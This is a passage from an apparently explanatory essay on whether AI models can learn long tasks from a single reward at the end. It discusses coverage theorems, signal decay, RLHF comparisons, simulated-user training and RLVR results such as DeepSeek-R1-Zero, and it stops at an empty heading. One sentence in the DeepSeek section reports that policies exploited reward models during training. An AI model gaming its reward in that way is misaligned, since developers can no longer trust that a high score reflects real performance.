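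In each round, their optimistic algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function that fit the totals so far and predict a high return, then runs the corresponding policy. It also runs that policy for only the first step, the first two steps, and so on, switching to a fixed reference policy for the rest, to find where the prediction fails. The number of trajectories it needs grows as coverability × d × H³/ε², where d describes the complexity of the candidate functions. A comparable algorithm given every step's reward needs fewer trajectories by only about a factor of H.

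On the silent lock, coverability is again 4¹⁰, because any full sequence might be the right one. But if the learner can see after each dial whether its choices so far are correct, there are only two states and four actions at each step, so coverability is at most 8. Even with this feedback, recordings of random dialling would still have a C of 4¹⁰. A learner that explores deliberately can therefore succeed where one limited to random recordings fails.

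The guarantee requires the candidate functions to include a good approximation to the truth, and the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem that Chen and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient. The order of learning also matters, because a learner that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck where it collects no useful data. In the worst case, no finite number of attempts is enough.

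They also prove that outcome supervision can be exponentially worse than step rewards in a task with only two steps, so length cannot be what makes this task hard. If the reward depends on d features, a learner that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only the sum needs a number exponential in d. The task is as hard as a known problem where the reward is zero unless an action points close to one unknown direction. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, so the learner must again search for a single combination.

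### Does the signal fade along the chain?

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than the coverage theorems. According to Emadi, each step after step t of a chain makes it harder to tell from final results whether step t went right, and the number of results needed grows exponentially with the distance from step t to the end.

The argument groups situations into abstract states, such as "within specification", "marginal" and "defective". The contraction coefficient η is an upper limit on how much of the statistical difference between two sets of states survives one further step. At η = 1 nothing need be lost, and at η = 0 nothing survives. For example, if there are two states and an item switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step, then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Let Δ² be the difference that a right or wrong step t makes to the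 state immediately afterwards. To tell the two cases apart with total error ε, a test needs at least

n = (1 − ε)² / (ηᴴ⁻ᵗ × Δ²)

final results. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results can reveal something about steps up to roughly 110 from the end. At η = 0.7 the limit is 32 steps. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps even at η = 0.9.

This bound follows from standard inequalities and seems sound if the policy is fixed, every step weakens the evidence, and the result depends only on the last abstract state. But it covers only tests based on final results. A learner usually sees the intermediate steps too, so it can learn from late steps which states tend to lead to success, and from unlabelled recordings which early actions lead to those states.

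The bound's implications for training also depend on why the evidence fades. It may fade because later steps repair earlier mistakes or spoil earlier good work, so that an early step has little effect on the result. In the example with η = 0.9, a step 110 steps from the end changes the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a learner that cannot detect the effect loses very little. Coverage also need not worsen exponentially with chain length here, although Emadi gives that as the reason for placing this work outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues. If every abstract state can follow every other with at least some minimum probability, and the data policy tries every action, the recordings keep covering all the states however long the chain is.

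Evidence also weakens when mistakes are permanent, as on the lock. If each later step goes right with probability p and no mistake can be undone, Emadi's formulas give an η of at most p. The number of results needed then grows at least as fast as 1/pᴴ⁻ᵗ. Coverage worsens exponentially in this case, and the two papers' results agree. But p rises as the policy improves. If training raises it from 0.9 to 0.99, a million results are enough for about 1,100 steps, up from about 110.

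Emadi recommends adding intermediate checks, evenly spaced if every step blurs the evidence equally. To keep the required data polynomial in the chain's length H, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H, which is almost as fast as the chain itself. Even one check can help a great deal, as the lock with a light after the fifth dial shows.

*The Critical Horizon* also claims, less convincingly, that repeated attempts from the same point soon stop helping. This assumes that the results of the attempts are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, for instance, 500 attempts would be worth only five independent ones. But the paper also acknowledges that attempts are independent when the policy samples each one separately from the same point, which removes the limit. The paper is a preprint, its code is to be released "upon acceptance", and several citations are still question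 marks.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis submitted to the University of Hong Kong, lists a separation of order n/log n in a section on when supervision helps. A separation of that order would be polynomial, so it would not support the claim that long chains need exponentially more feedback.

### Comparisons instead of scores

The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF carry less information than scores, but this doesn't always make learning fundamentally harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) showed in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that if the preferences reflect an underlying reward, a learner can convert comparisons into approximate rewards and use existing algorithms with little overhead. But if people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no reward function can produce their preferences, and the learner has to look for an equilibrium of a game instead of maximizing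 a reward.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons of entire trajectories. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their total rewards. In the simplest version, a trajectory with reward R beats one with reward R′ with probability eᴿ/(eᴿ + eᴿ′). Their bound depends on coverability in the same way as the bound for scores, and on the horizon in almost the same way, so using comparisons instead of scores does not by itself make the feedback needed grow exponentially with length.

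The number of comparisons needed can still grow exponentially with task length, because it also depends on the range of possible rewards. In the offline version by Jia and colleagues, the bound on this number includes a factor of e⁴ⱽ, where V is the largest possible total reward. If every extra step widens the range of total rewards, V grows with the length H, and the bound becomes exponential in H. The factor is about 55 at V = 1 and about 485 million at V = 5. Jia and colleagues regard this kind of dependence as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model, in which a trajectory that is better by 1 wins 73 percent of comparisons and one that is better by 5 wins 99.3 percent. When nearly every comparison goes the same way, the learner finds out which trajectory is better but very little about how much better.

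The table shows how the required feedback grows under each set of assumptions, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Growth in required feedback |
|---|---|
| One yes or no at the end, and no other sign of progress | Aᴴ |
| A yes or no after every k steps | (H/k) × Aᵏ |
| A fixed number of recognisable states, the same rules at every step, total reward at most 1 | Logarithmic in H |
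| Recorded trajectories with total rewards (Jia and colleagues) | At most H³ × C |
| Trajectories the learner collects, with total rewards (Chen and colleagues) | At most H³ × coverability |
| Two steps, a reward with d features, and only the total visible | Exponential in d |
| Final results alone, used to judge step t when evidence fades by η per step (Emadi) | At least (1/η)ᴴ⁻ᵗ |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of recorded trajectories | At most H³ × C × V² × e⁴ⱽ |

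## Is being helpful a long chain with one reward at the end?

Premises 1 and 2 describe helpful work as a long series of correct steps that is judged once, at the end. How well this description fits depends on what someone judges and when. An assistant can help with a single reply, such as telling the firm's owner how to export the old customer records. It can help over a whole session, such as an afternoon spent planning the migration with the owner. Its help may also become clear only later, once the firm has used the new system for a month and no customer has phoned about a missing order.

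### A single reply

A language model writes one token at a time, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred actions. A human judge reads the finished reply, compares it with another and picks the better one, rather than evaluating each action. The judge can do this as soon as both replies are written, without waiting for a later outcome.

Standard RLHF is set up this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a "bandit environment", meaning that each attempt has a single decision. The program presents a customer's prompt, the policy replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends.

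*Back to Basics* (2024) explains why this simplification does little harm. The reward model's score attaches only to the last token, and every earlier token receives just the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. But in a conversation, the user may say something unexpected between replies.

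*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, uses two replies that score 3 and 1 to show how credit is assigned. The average is 2, so every token of the first reply gets a credit of +1 and every token of the second gets −1. Treating each reply as a single unit also explains why developers almost always set the discount factor to 1. A discount factor multiplies a reward by a number such as 0.99 for each step of delay. At 0.99, the first token of a 500-token reply would get less than 1 percent of the reward, although a reader may care about the opening as much as the end.

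Treating the reply as one action shortens the horizon but doesn't reduce the number of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-token replies, far too many to search blindly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore still classes the feedback as sparse. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a credit-assignment problem among the tokens. Finer rewards don't reliably solve the problem. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), rewarding segments of text worked better than rewarding the whole reply, but rewarding every sentence or every token generally did not.

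### How few comparisons were enough

Early work on learning from preferences is more encouraging than these worries suggest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward function. They compared short clips of the robot in pairs and chose the better one each time. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the robot's reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward.

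Later attempts had mixed results. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), which proposes a rival method, reran the 2017 approach with 350 comparisons and obtained one backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) obtained repeated double backflips from 300 comparisons, but needed a reward model that used the robot's recent history. A reward model given only the robot's current state could not count rotations, and the robot failed to learn.

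The backflip is sometimes taken to show that a rare verdict is enough, but the verdicts were not rare in the relevant sense. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and the reward model paid the robot at every step. What Christiano and colleagues showed is that people can supply a dense reward cheaply. In the driving game Enduro, for example, an agent acting at random seldom passes another car. The judges favoured any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the game's own score. (Montezuma's Revenge was not among the seven Atari games in the study.)

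Ouyang and colleagues used one judgment per reply. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there were between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, many of them overlapping. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of InstructGPT's performance, since the model had first trained on demonstrations written by people, and GPT-3 could already write fluent text.

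Why should one score per reply work at all, given the record of sparse reward in games? Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, answer that the score doesn't stay at the end. The training signal for each token is the reward accumulated from that token onwards, so the final score reaches every token and the sparse reward becomes a dense signal. In algorithms such as PPO, a second network also predicts the final score as the text grows, and each token earns credit for changing the prediction, much as the steps of a game did in RUDDER:

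credit = reward now + γ × prediction after the token − prediction before it

Here γ is the discount factor. Xiao and Zhu add that the quality of a text often becomes clear only once someone has read all of it, so a person's judgement at the end, though sparse, is very informative and accurate.

The first part of this answer can't explain the difference from games, because DQN and its successors also passed rewards back to earlier steps. In most attempts at Montezuma's Revenge, the reward they passed back was zero. The difference must come from the judgement itself. A reward model gives almost any two replies different scores, even two bad ones, so the policy gets a learning signal from the first batch.

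The comparisons are also not perfectly accurate. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would have chosen the truly better reply about 84 percent of the time, and a comparison between evenly matched candidates would provide about 0.36 bits of information. That is still about thirty times as much information as the owner's verdict on a ten-step migration by an assistant that gets half its steps right.

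For a single reply, premise 2 is mostly wrong, because the feedback comes promptly and on a scale. Premise 1 holds only if we count each token as a step.

### A whole session

Rewarding replies one at a time creates a different problem. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function to split a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply first asks about the user's preferences. A language model judge rated the program as more helpful. A test of task success gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When Wu and colleagues instead scored each reply by what happened over the next two or three turns, the question did much better.

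To calculate such a score, they take the conversation so far, h, add the reply m, and let a simulated user continue the conversation. The user is another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing a person with a goal g. The reward for m is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward(m) = average of R(h, m, f | g) over simulated continuations f

R adds task success to a judge model's rating of engagement and subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. To save computation, each continuation runs for at most w turns. The method handles credit assignment by replaying the conversation from the same point with different replies, which is possible because the user is a program.

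Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the version they trained with online DPO, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches a target.

| | Document editing (BLEU) | Coding (pass rate, %) | Maths (% correct) |
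|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Untrained model told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The reported average improvement of 18.5 percent is relative to the second row, and the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The model still failed most of the coding and maths tasks. The paper reports a 46.3 percent gain in interactivity as rated by a judge model, but the training reward included this kind of rating.

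The comparison between reward schemes bears more directly on premise 1. In document editing, rewards based on later turns as well as the immediate reply did better than rewards based on the immediate reply alone, and Wu and colleagues judged that looking two turns ahead best balanced benefit and cost. Much of the useful information about a reply therefore seems to arrive within the next two turns, even though a session may last ten.

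In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM, and the work took 10.4 percent less time. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent for the untrained model. But the training also reduced the share of clear questions it answered directly, from 90 percent to 72 percent.

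More recent work raises doubts about the simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a smaller model on simulated conversations of up to five turns, with a single score at the end of each, and varied only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a role-playing language model, the kind of simulator used for CollabLLM, won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the same assistant without this training, a result indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages won 58.1 percent.

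The first assistant learned to do better with the role-playing simulator, raising its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people still didn't prefer it. So whether the same sparse reward worked depended on the kind of simulated user the assistant trained with. This weakens any claim that rests only on role-played users. It doesn't refute CollabLLM's own user study, because Suh and colleagues used a different model and did not calculate look-ahead rewards.

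*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) also tests how much an assistant can learn from one score per conversation. Ordinary training with such a score raised an assistant's accuracy on competition maths from 69.1 to 74.1 percent. In the paper's own method, the assistant drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond, and revises the draft if it predicts dissatisfaction. Training also rewards the assistant for accurately predicting the user's words, which provides a dense signal. With this method, accuracy rose to 79.6 percent.

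Most of the improvement over the untrained assistant did not depend on the dense signal. A version with the same drafting routine, but without training on the predictions, reached 77.8 percent. That is 1.8 points lower than with the training, a gap about the size of the standard error. Prediction training probably helps, since it raised the score in all six comparisons that Zeng and colleagues ran across maths, coding and writing. These results, too, come entirely from simulated users.

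Premise 2 is therefore partly true of sessions. A developer may well give only one score per conversation, but the user's replies contain information even without a reward attached. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on the model's individual replies, and these notes supplement the task reward.

### A benefit that shows only later

Judges have trouble predicting consequences even when they can assess quality. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their labellers whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The people in the CollabLLM study rated their documents at the end of the conversation, so a high rating for a personal statement doesn't show whether it later won the applicant a place.

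Premise 2 fits this range best, but waiting a month for a result doesn't make the task longer, because it adds no decisions. If an assistant performs 1,000 migrations in parallel and each verdict takes four weeks, the developer still collects 13,000 verdicts a year. But the developer can revise the policy in response only about 13 times. That limit would badly hamper a learner that has to discover one stage before it can practise the next, as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge did, though it might not hamper one that starts out fairly competent.

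Delayed feedback can also reflect events other than the assistant's work. By the time a customer phones about a missing order, a clerk may have deleted it by hand. Collecting more verdicts can average out such accidents if they are unrelated to what the assistant did, but this requires more migrations. Asking for a rating on the same day avoids the delay, but the rating may measure something other than helpfulness.

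### Where the comparison with a game fails, and where it holds

The records migration contains all three ranges, and it differs from the route to the first key in several ways that make learning easier.

| Feature | Route to the first key | Records migration |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Nothing until the key | Share of records that arrive intact |
| Acceptable routes | Few | Several file formats, and some steps in any order |
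| Mistakes | A fall ends the attempt | The assistant can undo most of them before the full import |
| Comments on the way | None | The owner can object at the trial import |

A graded score works like the combination lock display that counted correct dials. A migration that preserves 9,900 of 10,000 records is better than one that preserves 9,000, and a model can learn from the difference even if the owner would reject both.

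Success by chance is also much more likely when several routes are acceptable. Random dialling opens the ten-dial lock about once in a million attempts. If two of the four settings on every dial were acceptable, it would open the lock once in 1,024 attempts, and if three were, about once in 18.

Fixing mistakes along the way also raises the chance of success. Suppose each step goes right with probability 0.9, and the assistant notices and fixes 80 percent of its mistakes. The effective chance per step is then 0.98, and the chance of a clean migration rises from 35 to 82 percent. In the coding conversations in Zeng and colleagues' study, their assistant used the user's feedback when its first program failed a test, and ended with an average of 46 percent of tests passed. With ordinary training, conversations stopped after the first program, and the average stayed at 30 percent.

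Objections have drawbacks, though. When *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) gave simulated users preferences about how an assistant should work with them, the assistants solved fewer problems because the users spent their turns correcting violations instead of working on the task. An owner who has to object to every date format may also give up and accept a poor result.

The comparison holds better for irreversible steps, unnoticed errors, and results that arrive weeks later. The first two occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents opened easy doors with keys they needed for the last room. In the migration, switching off the old system is irreversible. Dropping the contact permissions is easy to miss because the record count still matches and the import runs without an error message. The owner may learn of it weeks later, from a customer who opted out of advertising but received some anyway.

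These features are most dangerous in combination. If the old system is still available, the owner can restore the permissions after the first complaint, but can't recall messages already sent. If the old system is gone, the owner may have nothing to restore the permissions from. Merging two customers who share a name carries the same risk.

Suppose the assistant can repair 80 percent of its mistakes in the other eight steps, but notices none of those it makes when merging duplicates or carrying over permissions. The chance of a clean migration is then 0.98⁸ × 0.9², or about 69 percent. Of the 31 percent of migrations that fail, roughly three in five include a mistake in at least one of those two steps, so the owner's feedback comes latest for most of the remaining failures.

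Checking a sample of records before the switch-off can provide some of this feedback earlier. If 1 percent of customers have lost their permissions, a random sample of 100 records has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and a sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance. But the check works only if the person comparing the records thinks to look at the permissions.

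## Why can a pretrained language model learn from one reward at the end?

A program can check the results of some tasks, such as competition maths problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests. For these tasks, developers can train a language model without human judges or reward models, using a single reward at the end of each attempt that depends on whether the result is right or wrong. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens, so premises 1 and 2 describe RLVR much better than they describe RLHF on single replies. If long tasks and late rewards were enough to prevent learning, RLVR should fail.

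### One round of training

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G attempts at the same question, and a program scores each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

credit for attempt i = (r_i − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

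Training makes every token in the attempts with positive credit more likely and every token in the others less likely. A cap limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a small penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt gets +1.73 credit and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to that update.

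GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected. It relies on many attempts to average out these errors in credit.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known result comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the AI company DeepSeek. Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained to predict text on a dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped the usual training on worked examples and applied GRPO directly to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

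The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. It did not depend on how the model reasoned. The researchers avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs, and a trial of step rewards brought too little benefit to justify the resources it used.

Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 updates, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to about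 90 percent.

The model also began to write longer solutions and check them. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent, although no reward was specifically for using them. The longer token limit may have contributed, because scores and solution lengths both jumped when the researchers introduced it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is strong evidence that a learner can master a long chain of steps from one reward at the end. However, it started from a model that had already learned a lot in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining text contained a great deal of maths and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper credits this exposure with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out.

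Later results suggest that the starting model matters a great deal. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists AIME 2024 scores for several models. (It gives DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score as 71.0, a lower figure than DeepSeek's paper now reports.)

| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 43.3 |
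| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 |

A model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion, so size alone doesn't decide the result, although the training methods also differed. The last row used distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, imitation worked much better than training on verdicts.

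Reinforcement learning can also add very little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models made by applying reinforcement learning to a small distilled model. One project had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

### How pretraining changes the odds

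If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The last column of the table gives the average information in one verdict.

| Pass rate | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | 0.47 |
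| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 156 million | 0.000000003 |

At a pass rate of 0.01, nearly half of all groups of 64 attempts contain a success, so training can begin. At a pass rate of one in ten billion, even 5.3 million attempts, as many as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of including a success.

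A network with random weights starts in the bottom row or far below it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of writing a given pair of tokens is about one in 2.5 billion, and a solution needs hundreds of tokens. Pretraining moves many questions from the bottom row to higher rows, because a model that has read a lot of mathematics puts most of its probability on text that at least resembles a solution. After the first success, another becomes more likely, as does a group with both right and wrong attempts.

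Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the same explanation for the contrast with Atari. They think learning from scratch is nearly impossible for a language model because there are far more possible texts than possible moves in a game. A pretrained model can learn because it already produces reasonable attempts, some of which earn a reward.

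### What the base model saves

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines whether a learner needs a good starting model or whether better exploration could replace it. The paper separately counts the verdicts the learner requests and the times it must sample a response from a model, a proxy for computing time.

They measure the base model's coverage with a number C, as Jia and colleagues do, but they compare the probabilities of whole responses instead of single steps. If the best policy always gives a certain response and the base model gives it 1 percent of the time, C is at least 100.

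Ordinary methods sample from the current policy and depend on finding a success by chance. In the worst case, they need at least roughly min(C, e^(R/β)) verdicts, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. The second quantity matters because a strong penalty keeps the best permitted policy close to the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, e^(R/β) is about 22,000.

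Methods that deliberately seek informative responses can do much better. If d features describe every response, these methods need about d²/ε² verdicts to come within ε of the best policy, no matter how poor the coverage is. Each verdict gives information about features that many other responses share, so the learner doesn't have to find the best response by chance.

But Foster and colleagues also prove a lower limit on computation. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must sample from a model at least about as many times as the smaller of C and e^(R/β). Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs close to the fewest possible verdicts, and its computing time grows polynomially with C. They also show that, under further assumptions, a learner that explores in several steps can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. This resembles Jia and colleagues' theorem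 on single-step coverage.

These proofs apply to a simple class of policies, roughly a language model in which only the last layer changes. If they carry over, premise 3 conflates a shortage of feedback with a shortage of computation. A learner with a poor start may need only a modest number of verdicts, but finding the right responses to submit for judgement may take an infeasible amount of computation. Using more computation to get by with fewer verdicts could help where verdicts take weeks and computation is plentiful, as long as C is in the thousands and not the billions.

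### New abilities or sharper old ones?

If the base model has to produce a success before training can reinforce it, training may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

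Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 10 percent of its attempts and the second in 2 percent. After training, the model solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 6 to 45 percent, but pass@256 has fallen from almost 100 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. On two sampled problems, the base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's across the whole range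 of k.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, because a maths answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On a test easier than AIME, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning, and on AIME five of six did. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible.

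In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 updates more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point, or about seven problems. The next 300 raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Three of the six algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model at pass@256. So the narrowing is real, but in these data it looks more like a result of training too long on too few problems than an unavoidable effect of training.

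*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues for this interpretation. It tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that a fair number become solvable during training, including some from a benchmark outside the training set. At the same time, the model becomes unable to solve a growing number of other problems, so the total number of solvable problems hides the gain.

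Some of the gain could be luck. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.002 has a 60 percent chance of producing no success in 256 attempts, and a 40 percent chance of producing at least one in the next 256 without any training. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result of a second experiment, which restricted updates to problems from the bucket with no successes in eight attempts and still raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

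*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model can seem to have gained a new ability when training has only made it better at steps it could already do. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent, of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70 percent, it solves the whole problem in about 17 percent of attempts.

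To test this, the researchers invented puzzles that could not have appeared in the pretraining text. In one, the model adds movements along a line, with distances written in base 7 and letters standing for the digits. For example, moving 3 forward and 33 back gives 30 back. The models trained only on problems with a single operation and were tested on chains of two to five operations. Of the test problems that the base models failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 percent at least one time in eight, with an average pass rate of about 60 percent. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole chain fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

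Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they define an ability by whether the model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. That depends heavily on what number counts as realistic. In their example, a model with a pass rate of 0.24 percent has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and it would probably succeed within a thousand. The training rewarded every single step, so the experiment doesn't test whether one reward for a whole five-step chain would have been enough. It does support the sparse-feedback argument by showing that practice on short tasks can raise the success rate on a long task from near zero. The practice also made the Llama and Gemma models lose some single-step skills.

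Other 2026 work is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, but one run is limited evidence for such a general claim. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the probabilities of models' outputs but left their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

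*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that developers should treat keeping rare correct solutions, making common ones reliable, and discovering new ones as separate problems. The usual reward at the end works well for the second. Both camps accept that it can raise pass@1 substantially, which contradicts the general claim that a model can't learn a long task from a reward at the end. They disagree about tasks where the base model's pass rate is close to zero, and for those tasks the exploration part of premise 3 remains a serious argument.

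### How much can one verdict teach?

A right-or-wrong verdict carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail verdict carries an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at 0.01. At 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits, but a failure carries only about 0.014 because it was almost certain. A developer with a fixed number of verdicts therefore gets the most information from questions that the model solves about half the time.

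If we ignore the reward for format and treat every verdict as right or wrong, the 5.3 million verdicts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Even at only one bit per token, the pretraining text would have supplied nearly three million times as much.

Learning from one reward at the end is inefficient, and becomes more so as tasks get longer. The model may write 30,000 tokens to get a single bit of information. If a task takes ten times as many tokens and its pass rate is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the model has to write about 124 times as many tokens for each bit.

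The small amount of information also limits how much the model could have learned from training. All the verdicts from the run would fit in about 333,000 numbers of 16 bits each, while the model has 671 billion parameters. So the model can't have learned mathematics from scratch from the verdicts, and a developer may need to change only a small part of a model to store everything it can learn from such training.

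But a little information can change behaviour a lot. It takes only 20 bits to pick out one of a million ways of working. If a pretrained model can already try several approaches and check its answer, but seldom does, the verdicts only have to make it do so more often. If the model had never learned algebra, they would have to supply far more information. The small number of bits per verdict is therefore a good argument against learning everything from sparse rewards, but a weak one against using them to improve a capable model.

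### Does guidance make the result predictable?

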